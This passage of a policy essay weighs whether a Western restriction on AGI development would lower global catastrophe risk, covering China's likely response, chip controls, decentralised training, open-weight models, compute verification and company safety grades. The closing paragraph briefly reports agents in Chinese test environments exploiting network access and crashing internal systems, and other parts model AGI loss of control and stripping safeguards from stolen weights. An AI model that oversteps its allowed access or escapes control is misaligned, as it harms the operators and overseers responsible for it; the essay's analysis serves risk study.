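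The United States may also be able to rebuild a lead it has given up. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally capable AI. An American laboratory that had let its lead shrink could therefore pull ahead again, but only by racing at the stage when opponents of an early slowdown most want it to be careful. The plan would fail if China had acquired many more chips in the meantime.

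The argument also assumes that a government with a comfortable lead would use it. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead would feel comfortable. Several people in Washington told Qian that a bigger lead would make them happier with pacing, but none had a clear answer when Qian asked how big it should be. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", but the same reasoning could apply to a lead of 12 months.

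Qian blames this partly on a habit of counting Chinese strengths that do little for frontier AI. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips. People then treat each such strength as another reason to get further ahead before regulating.

This argument is about politics, so a better estimate of the lead wouldn't settle it. A government could commit in advance, for instance by passing a law that limits development only while an agreed index shows China at least six months behind. The AI Futures Project suggests a flexible version, in which the government would relax its limit on risk if China accelerated.

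### Where restricted work could go

Western laboratories might respond to a restriction by moving. Chinese companies have done something similar. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, and the next year it had to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through overseas affiliates. Many then rented computing power in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Washington took another three years to restrict those rentals.

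Data centres are easier to control than people or money, because American rules can apply to American chips abroad. The new rental rule applies worldwide, so moving the servers to another country doesn't avoid it. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said that losing all its overseas computing could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. If American companies tried to move, the United States could likewise license chips only to data centres that followed the restriction. Enforcement would still be imperfect. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* quotes a consultant who thinks middlemen may be able to lease computing power for Chinese companies in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

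People of Chinese origin made up 35.7 percent of top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, and they have had little reason to leave so far. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. A 1 or 2 percent increase in training costs wouldn't give these researchers a reason to leave, but a full ban could, because it would end the work that attracts them to the United States. A Shanghai investor who was worried about engineers leaving China told Mint that talent may follow computing power. Researchers could leave the United States for the same reason after a ban.

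The researchers who left would take their knowledge with them. They could give followers some of the methods that a ban was supposed to deny them, and so speed up the followers' progress just when they had no leader to copy.

Investors could also pay for a new laboratory in an unrestricted country, unless the law covered foreign investment. The laboratory would still need chips, so the effect would depend heavily on which countries joined the restriction. If only the United States joined, the laboratory could open in London or Tokyo and try to buy chips from TSMC in Taiwan. Some of the risk would then move to allied countries, whose developers might be about as careful as American ones.

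If the allies joined the restrictions, the laboratory would have to move outside their countries, and they could refuse to supply it there. The AI Futures Project's *why america wins* explains that TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands has ever made. The group thinks China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its sanctions poorly. Strict enforcement that also covered key equipment and components could delay China's independence in chipmaking until the late 2030s. Until then, a laboratory that had moved to China would have to compete with Chinese companies for the same scarce chips.

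## Whether other governments would carry on

A state that could build AGI within a few years might still not try. The probability that a follower builds the first AGI under the restriction, c', is therefore the chance that a follower makes a serious attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds before the horizon. In the illustrative example, c' was 0.6 under a full ban, which would fit a follower that is 80 percent likely to try and, if it tries, 75 percent likely to succeed in time. If the chance of an attempt were 40 percent instead, c' would be 0.3, and the ban would remove 68 percent of the global risk rather than 37 percent.

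### What Beijing and Chinese companies want

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks Beijing is more interested in applying AI across the economy than in building AGI. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 supports this view, since its main targets are for adoption. The plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

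Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also find that China does not, at least in public, talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when politicians fear falling behind.

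But a claim can serve the people who make it and still be true, and a secret state project would leave few public traces. Beijing's chip policy is better evidence. It told Chinese companies to hold off on buying Nvidia's H200, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing "a paucity of orders" in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government racing to build AGI would probably buy every good chip it could get. Beijing seems to care more about having its own chip industry, although a government that wants AGI and expects a long race might do the same. The American record is mixed too. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, which is odd for a government that says it is racing.

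Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng has called it DeepSeek's goal, and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) describes it as its mission. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025 and named superintelligence as the eventual aim. Such statements are easy to make and help with recruitment and fundraising, but these companies also train some of the best models outside the United States. China could carry on without a government plan for AGI if Beijing simply left its companies alone.

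Governments have spent modestly on AI compared with private companies. In 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), roughly 1 percent of what five American companies planned to spend in 2026. The best-known proposal for a state crash programme came from the United States, where in 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

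Beijing's priorities could change as AGI gets closer. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. A system that came visibly close to it would end that dismissal, and a Western ban might too. If a government gave up an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars because its products were becoming too powerful, Chinese generals would have good reason to take those products seriously.

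### Four possible responses

The table extends the example of a full ban, where the risk without the ban is 0.19. The inputs are invented, to show how much other governments' response to the ban affects the risk.

| Response | Chance of a serious attempt | Chance that it succeeds in time | c' | m_F' | Counterfactual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 80% | 75% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 37% |
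| Speed up | 100% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.25 | −5% |
| Slow down | 50% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 76% |
| Adopt similar limits | 10% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 92% |

If Beijing makes no decision, Chinese companies will keep developing AI and competing with one another for customers and investors. In that case, c' rises only because the West is no longer there to reach AGI first.

China's government might speed up if it believed that the first AGI would give its owner lasting military superiority and saw that the Americans had stopped developing AGI. It might also speed up if it feared that the ban was cover for a secret American project. State money and requisitioned chips would raise c', and haste and secrecy would probably raise m_F', the probability that the follower's AGI is misaligned. The ban backfires in the table only because both rise. If m_F' stayed at 0.2, the ban would still remove 16 percent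 of the risk.

China could plausibly slow down if its effort is mainly a response to American effort. The Chinese government would have less reason to tolerate risks at home if it did not fear an American AGI, and Chinese companies could release models less often if they had no stronger ones to match. Chinese regulators have held the industry back before, delaying models for months in 2023. A slower project also has more time for safety work, so m_F' falls in that row.

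China might adopt similar limits because the evidence that persuaded the West also persuaded Beijing, or because a treaty required it. The remaining risk would come from projects that broke the rules. These projects would be less likely to succeed, but a hidden project can't easily have outsiders check its work, so its m_F' is the highest in the table.

P0 is the same in every row, so a forecaster can weight each reduction by the probability of that response and add them up. But the response may change over time. Beijing could welcome a Western ban, give its companies little direction for five years, and then start a crash programme when somebody showed that AGI was within reach. A forecaster would class this as slowing down over a short horizon but as speeding up over a long one.

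### Whether racing makes a rival race

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that a state should do whatever gets it to AGI before its competitors. The paper presents the reasoning for this view as a prisoner's dilemma, with the following payoffs for each state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 4 | 2 |

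Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, getting 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if neither raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this reasoning for two main reasons. They think the payoffs overstate the benefits of racing, because a race makes an AI takeover or a preventive war more likely, and either would harm the winner too. They also argue that racing makes the rival more likely to race. A state that races should therefore expect to end up in the bottom right cell, where both race, while a state that holds back has some influence over which of the top two cells it ends up in.

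How much restraint would have to influence the rival depends on the payoffs. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the state does, in which case the state gets 2. If the rival races with probability q when the state holds back, holding back is worth 3(1 − q), which is more than 2 only if q is below one third. But if a race is so dangerous that two racing states get only 0.5 each, holding back is better whenever q is below five sixths. According to the paper, its numbers should not be taken literally, because only their order matters. Even so, restraint has to change the rival's behaviour a great deal on the original payoffs, while a modest influence is enough if a race is more dangerous.

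Rendall and colleagues make a similar argument about China, which they say isn't obviously racing now but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. If they are right, a Western restriction would remove one of the main reasons for China to race before it had properly begun. This is a good argument against provoking Beijing, but a weaker forecast of what Beijing would do after a ban, because DeepSeek and Alibaba have commercial reasons to continue that don't depend on fear of the United States.

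One precedent for restraint is President Nixon's decision in 1969 to renounce biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His decision helped to produce a treaty banning them, which opened for signature in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. Giving up these weapons was also easy for Nixon because the United States still had nuclear weapons, whereas a government that gave up AGI might have no equivalent.

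### How Beijing might read a restriction

Chinese officials could take Western restraint for weakness. A country frightened by its own models, with politicians fighting over them, would look like one that China could overtake by waiting. Chinese officials could also see the restrictions as an attempt to contain China and preserve the American lead. Amodei's plan would encourage that view, since the democracies would approach Beijing only after agreeing among themselves.

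Chinese comment in September 2026 tended to be suspicious. The foreign ministry complained about "fear-mongering", and the headline of Qi's article in Global Times dismissed the American dispute over a slowdown as "not real conflict". Both were reactions to essays and voluntary promises, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a binding law that it could watch American companies obey.

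Chip controls make it much easier to believe that Western restrictions are meant to contain China. The US Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips three days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

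A ban combined with tight chip controls would therefore make a Chinese attempt less likely to succeed, though perhaps more likely to happen. In the example, suppose the controls provoked Beijing enough to raise the chance of an attempt from 80 percent to 100 percent. They would still lower c' if they cut the attempt's chance of success from 75 percent to below 60 percent. Effective controls could probably do that, because China's computing power depends heavily on foreign chips. Controls that let many chips through might provoke Beijing without holding it back much.

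### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI risks. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round in September 2026. President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Xi visited the White House a few days later and urged safeguards, while Trump resisted curbs (*‘Under human control’*, The Business Times, 2026).

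During the visit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Both say the talks will cover "risks and benefits", but neither passage commits anyone to limit development.

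On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the Shenzhen meeting nine days later, Xi called for cooperation to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump then told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", a departure from his earlier argument that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when they would be negotiated.

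Bessent described a more specific understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war, so it would not slow the development of AGI even if both sides followed it. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

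China and the US set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue takes the stage") in Taiwan's United Daily News. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly of the National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder to agree on anything. A Western restriction that shortened the American lead would strengthen that belief.

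### From a restriction to an agreement

Western restrictions could still help negotiators, partly by creating reporting rules and expertise that an agreement would need. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that an incident channel can't work until each government requires its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. A Western safety rule that required reporting would provide the American half of that system. A Western limit on compute would also force officials to learn how to measure what companies do with their chips, a skill any treaty inspector would need.

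A restriction would also show that the United States was willing to pay for safety. Until now, American negotiators have had to ask China for caution while their own president promised not to "stifle" AI. A law that cost American companies money would be harder for China to dismiss as a trick.

However, the law would give China much of what it could have gained from a treaty. If American companies have already stopped, Beijing gets a safer world and a chance to take the lead without signing anything. The United States would then enter talks having already made its largest concession, which negotiators usually try to avoid.

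Congress could partly solve this with a conditional law that banned certain kinds of development for two years and then lapsed unless China had adopted similar limits. But the threat to resume would weaken as the American lead shrank. If Chinese developers kept half their speed, a seven-month lead would be gone after 14 months, and American companies would then be threatening to restart a race in which neither side was ahead. The United States would still have its advantage in chips, so it could offer to sell China more of them or threaten to sell fewer. Trump has played down the threat to sell fewer, saying after Shenzhen that China makes chips too and will make its own if the United States won't sell.

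Governments can cooperate in some ways without a treaty. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so whoever learns how to control one has a reason to share the method. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If China carried on as in the first row of the table, and shared methods cut m_F' from 0.20 to 0.15, the ban would remove 53 percent of the risk instead of 37 percent. This assumes that the methods exist and that Chinese developers would use them.

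### What binding every major state would require

The most detailed plan for stopping everyone comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Its *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. That is roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4, released in 2023, so every current frontier model is far over the limit. People could keep using existing AI systems that the coalition considered safe.

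MIRI assumes that the members won't trust each other, so much of the draft is about verification. Owners would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a facility that inspectors could monitor. That limit is far lower than the roughly 750 H100s in the American rule on rented chips. Inspectors would also need to know how many chips there are, and even a country that signed in good faith might not know where all its chips were. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill some 80,000 clusters of 16.

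The draft also bans research that would make superintelligence easier to build or the agreement harder to verify. Enforcing this ban is more intrusive than counting chips, because a researcher can work out a better training method with a small computer and a notebook. But the ban is hard to leave out, because better methods would eventually defeat a limit on hardware alone. Rendall and colleagues note that efforts to put atomic energy under international control met some of the same obstacles.

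MIRI believes that its agreement would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it when the draft came out in 2025, but it admits that the political will did not exist. The current dialogue between the United States and China is far from such an agreement. So far the two governments have agreed to tell each other when something has gone wrong, while MIRI's agreement would require them to open their data centres to inspectors and ban some research.

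### Other states

China is the only state outside the United States and its allies that has companies near the frontier. Russia has good mathematicians and programmers, but sanctions cut it off from advanced chips. India has many engineers but little computing power of its own. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have money and energy and are buying chips, but these are American designs that Washington can refuse to license. KJZZ reports that Trump said in November he would not let American companies build any data centres abroad. A ban like that would badly hurt the Gulf states' plans.

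Allied countries are better placed to carry on, because Britain, France, Japan and South Korea have researchers, money and access to the chip supply chain, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. They would count as followers only if they stayed out of the restriction. If they joined it, the remaining states would mostly have to start from published models and wait for cheaper hardware or better methods, so they would add little to c' over five years but could add much more over thirty.

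## Whether non-state groups could build it

Cheaper hardware and better methods would also help groups that belong to no government. These include companies in countries outside the restriction, small legal research groups such as university laboratories and start-ups, and criminal and ideological groups that work in secret. DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals are private companies too, but they depend so much on Beijing's permission that it makes more sense to count them with China.

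A group could train the first AGI itself, or it could modify and run a system that someone else made. A rich company in an unrestricted country might do either if it could get the chips. A small research group may have the skill to train the first AGI but lacks the money. A criminal group is likely to lack both the skill and the money, so it would probably have to start from another developer's model.

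The number of groups trying to build AGI is a poor guide to how many could. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted the 72 projects in 37 countries mentioned earlier. It did not assess whether any of them could succeed, because projects often don't publish their funding, computing power or the talent of their staff. It counted a project as active if the project had posted any update in the previous three years, even a blog post that showed no progress. The largest projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. The survey also left out most work on deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, unless the developers said they were trying to build AGI.

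Almost half of the projects in the survey were based in the United States, many of the others were in allied countries, and only five were in China. A Western restriction in 2020 would have covered most of them, at least formally.

### The cost of training from scratch

In 2024 Epoch AI found that the cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data up to July 2026, by which time the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's.

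The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of that on final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Some of the 2026 spending presumably paid for serving customers, but no small group could afford even a tenth of that quarter's total.

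Matching an older model is far cheaper. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 11 times as many and xAI's Grok 4 took 86 times as many, though it labels both figures speculative. Both American models came out in the summer of 2025, and all three models score within three points of one another on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If an H100 chip rents for two or three dollars an hour, the computing for Kimi K2.5's final training run would cost on the order of $10 million, which many companies and some criminal groups could afford.

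Non-state groups would still have to pay for researchers, data and failed experiments, which together cost far more than the final training run. A group trying to build AGI first would also lack stronger models to learn from, which Moonshot had when it developed Kimi K2.5.

### Training over the internet

A group that can't afford a data centre could try to borrow computing power from many smaller sources. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways to spread a training run over many places. A large company can link several of its own data centres, or a community can pool its members' computers over the internet.

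The first is a way for the largest developers to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Only the second could help a small group.

The obstacle is communication between chips. In a normal training run, the chips update one another several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains, and home internet connections are much too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way would take about 5,000 years over connections that upload 60 megabits a second.

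Researchers have found ways to send much less data between sites. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results, which cuts communication 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Sites can also round the numbers they send, or send only the most important ones. The loss of quality grows with the number of sites. Training at eight sites instead of one is like losing a third of the compute, and if that pattern continued, a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a run at one site.

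Several small companies have trained models this way. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and would score about 98 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. In December 2025 the largest active network, Templar, was training a 72-billion-parameter model with about a 300th of the computing power of a frontier data centre. The largest completed runs had used roughly a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4's training.

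The gap has been closing quickly. Since 2020 the largest training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs have recently grown fivefold a year. At those rates internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubts that this growth can last that long, because someone would have to supply the chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins on its members' machines. At its peak it could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4 needed. Bitcoin's network, with about $30 billion of equipment, shows that a decentralised system can grow much larger when it pays people to join.

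A network the size of Folding@home looks more worrying when compared with Kimi K2.5 than with Grok 4. It would have more than three times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, although the losses from spreading the work over thousands of machines could use up the whole margin. Training over the internet is therefore unlikely to produce the first AGI while large companies are still racing, but it might come close to matching systems that were at the frontier a year or two earlier.

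### Starting from somebody else's model

A group can also start from open weights or a stolen model, and running a model is much cheaper than making one. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 million to 171 million copies of a frontier model as agents at once, so a group with a millionth of that memory could run at least 33 copies.

How much a non-state group can do depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have been four months behind on average, or 8 points on its index. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of whether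 models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures how well two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, can attack computer systems. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

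AISI warns that these results can't be extended to other capabilities, so a four-month lag in hacking doesn't show that open models are four months behind in AI research, which matters more for building AGI. The trend may not hold even for hacking. AISI noted that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large jumps that open models might not repeat. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that it was the best open model so far but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

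Even if the lag were short, a small group would still have to improve an inherited model to reach AGI first. Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers better than other kinds of training, because each machine can spend most of its time generating attempts at a task and communicate only occasionally. Prime Intellect, a small company, pooled more than 800 machines in this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters, but the result did not come close to surpassing the best models.

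Inheritance becomes a much greater danger once somebody has built an AGI. If a company builds one that it can control, then publishes the weights or loses them to thieves, another group could remove the safeguards and retrain the system, perhaps so badly that it ends up with goals nobody intended. Nobody can recall the copies, and every group that has one adds its own chance of a catastrophe unless the first AGI protects everyone, as the basic formula assumes.

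A criminal group is much less likely than a state to steal a well-guarded model, but it could get the weights if someone else stole them and then published or sold them.

### Why costs fall and leaders stay ahead

In 2017 training a program to label photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use this example to explain who gains when training gets cheaper. They write a model's performance as

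p = f(i)

where i is the money spent on training compute. The function f combines the amount of computing a dollar buys with the performance that developers can get from that computing. Both improve, so f rises each year.

A given level of performance costs less each year, so more groups can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model each year (the performance effect). Large companies benefit from this too, and they still have more to spend than everyone else. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually find new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, which then spread to smaller groups. Large companies have also raised their spending faster than others and kept some of their best methods secret, which widens their lead over smaller groups.

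Suppose training an AGI would cost $100 billion today. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If better methods also cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, the cost falls about 4.2-fold a year. The table shows how long groups with smaller budgets would have to wait.

| Budget | Chips and methods improve as now | Methods improve at half speed | Only chips improve |
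|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 6.6 years |
| $100 million | 4.8 years | 7.7 years | 20 years |
| $1 million | 8 years | 13 years | 33 years |

These times cover only the final training run, and the $100 billion figure is invented. While large developers are free to continue, the actors in the lower rows hardly affect who builds the system first, because someone with $100 billion could build it immediately. A ban that stops the large developers removes their head start, but costs keep falling for everyone who ignores the ban.

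How fast they fall then depends on who is still doing research. If only the West stops, Chinese researchers keep improving methods and publishing many of them, so the first or second column applies. If China stops too and both governments restrict research, methods might improve very slowly. Chips could still get cheaper, because people would want them to run the AI systems that remain legal.

Pilz and colleagues also think that large developers could use their better models to protect everyone else, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. A ban would stop those defensive models from improving. But small groups would need years to catch up with the systems that existed when the ban began, and defenders could use those systems in the meantime. That would help most in computer security. Pilz and colleagues warn that attack may be so much easier than defence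 in biology that a better model doesn't help enough.

### Why it matters whether China stops too

The full-ban example can also include small groups. Suppose a small group would build AGI before the horizon in 10 percent of the futures in which no state or large company did, and would lose control of it 30 percent of the time, the figure used earlier for a hidden state project.

If the West alone stops, followers build the first AGI in 60 futures out of 100, and small groups build it in four of the other 40. Followers cause 12 catastrophes and small groups cause 1.2, or 9 percent of the total. Counting the small groups lowers the share of catastrophes the ban prevents from 37 to 31 percent.

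If China adopts similar limits, hidden projects come first in only five of 100 futures. Small groups come first in 9.5 of the other 95 and cause 2.85 catastrophes, compared with 1.5 from the hidden projects, so small groups account for about two thirds of the remaining risk. Including them lowers the reduction in risk from 92 to 77 percent, still far more than the West can achieve alone.

One in ten is probably much too high for a five-year horizon. The chance would be higher if only the West stops, because small groups could keep downloading better Chinese models. If China stops too, they would have only the models released by then, unless someone leaks a newer one.

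A joint halt might have to last decades, though. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that learning to build such systems safely could take that long. The halt would then outlast the 20 and 33 years in the table's last column, and the danger from small groups could grow from almost none to a lot before it ended. Slowing the fall in costs would therefore matter as much as stopping the first large projects.

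### What governments can detect

A frontier data centre is hard to hide. The planned expansion of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis would draw 1.5 gigawatts, about as much as one of the world's largest aluminium smelters. Such a site also needs many thousands of advanced chips, which come from a handful of suppliers. Barnett and Scher think governments can probably detect most frontier projects as long as training needs that many chips, but warn that this could change. Linking several large data centres wouldn't hide them, because each one and the cables between them would still be easy to find.

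Small clusters are much harder to find, but they are slow. MIRI's draft agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At the efficiency Epoch AI assumes for a frontier data centre, a cluster of 16 would take almost 20 years to train Kimi K2.5 and more than 1,600 years to train Grok 4.

Detection could fail if many small clusters worked together. Assuming the efficiency losses that Epoch AI extrapolates for training over the internet, a thousand clusters of 16 chips each could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in about a month, although one like Grok 4 would take more than six years. The organizers would have to obtain 16,000 advanced chips and keep a thousand owners quiet. Folding@home and Bitcoin grew by recruiting in public, which a secret project can't do. A legal network in a country outside the restriction could recruit openly, and its government might see no reason to stop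 it.

As methods improve, both times would shrink, so a limit of 16 chips that was safe in the first year of a halt might be too high by the tenth. Lowering it would bring many more people under inspection, including scientists and businesses with no interest in AGI.

Inspectors are even less likely to find a group that modifies an open model. The group may need only a few chips for a short time, and AISI notes that people can run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. Governments can do the most about this before a developer publishes the weights. For the strongest open models, Chinese companies and the Chinese government mostly decide whether to publish them.

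## How likely the eventual builder is to lose control

In most of the examples so far, every builder had the same 20 percent chance of losing control of its AGI. A restriction could change that chance, because the AGI might come from a different developer, under more or less pressure to hurry, and after more years of safety research. In the full-ban example, the global risk falls by 37 percent if followers are as careful as Western laboratories, but rises if they are more than about 1.6 times as likely as those laboratories to lose control.

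### Safety practices in the West and China

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The last column covers each company's plans and research for keeping control of very advanced AI.

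| Developer | Based in | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | UK | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
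| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three leading Western companies average 2.3 and the three Chinese companies 0.7, but nationality doesn't explain every grade. xAI scored lower than Z.ai and Alibaba, and Mistral came last. If xAI would otherwise have built the first AGI, a ban that led to Alibaba building it instead would replace one badly graded company with another. The index also leaves out ByteDance and Moonshot, although Moonshot's Kimi models are among the best in China.

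Many of the 37 indicators reward openness, so a company that tested its models carefully but kept the results private would get a poor grade. Ten of the indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether a company took part in the institute's own survey. Z.ai did, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

Chinese companies publish few safety-test results. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found published results for only 31 models, and only nine of those had results by launch. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model that covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The report has no comparable figure for American companies, though the leading ones publish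 safety reports for some major models. The count must also include many minor versions, since it averages about 95 releases per company.

Chinese regulation only partly makes up for this. The previous index, from December 2025, credited Chinese rules on content labelling and incident reporting with giving companies there "stronger baseline accountability" on some indicators, as quoted in Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. But China's binding rules mostly govern applications, and they don't require developers to assess the risks of their most capable models. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes did not appear set up to test frontier models itself. Z.ai had indicated that it was developing a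 plan for existential risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but six months later it still had no published safety framework.

The public might never hear about a Chinese equivalent of the July incident at OpenAI. Chinese companies must report serious incidents to the authorities, but neither China nor the United States has a general national rule requiring companies to tell the public. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville searched Chinese technical papers for incidents. The papers describe agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and a few that crashed internal systems. None describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or attacking an outside organisation.

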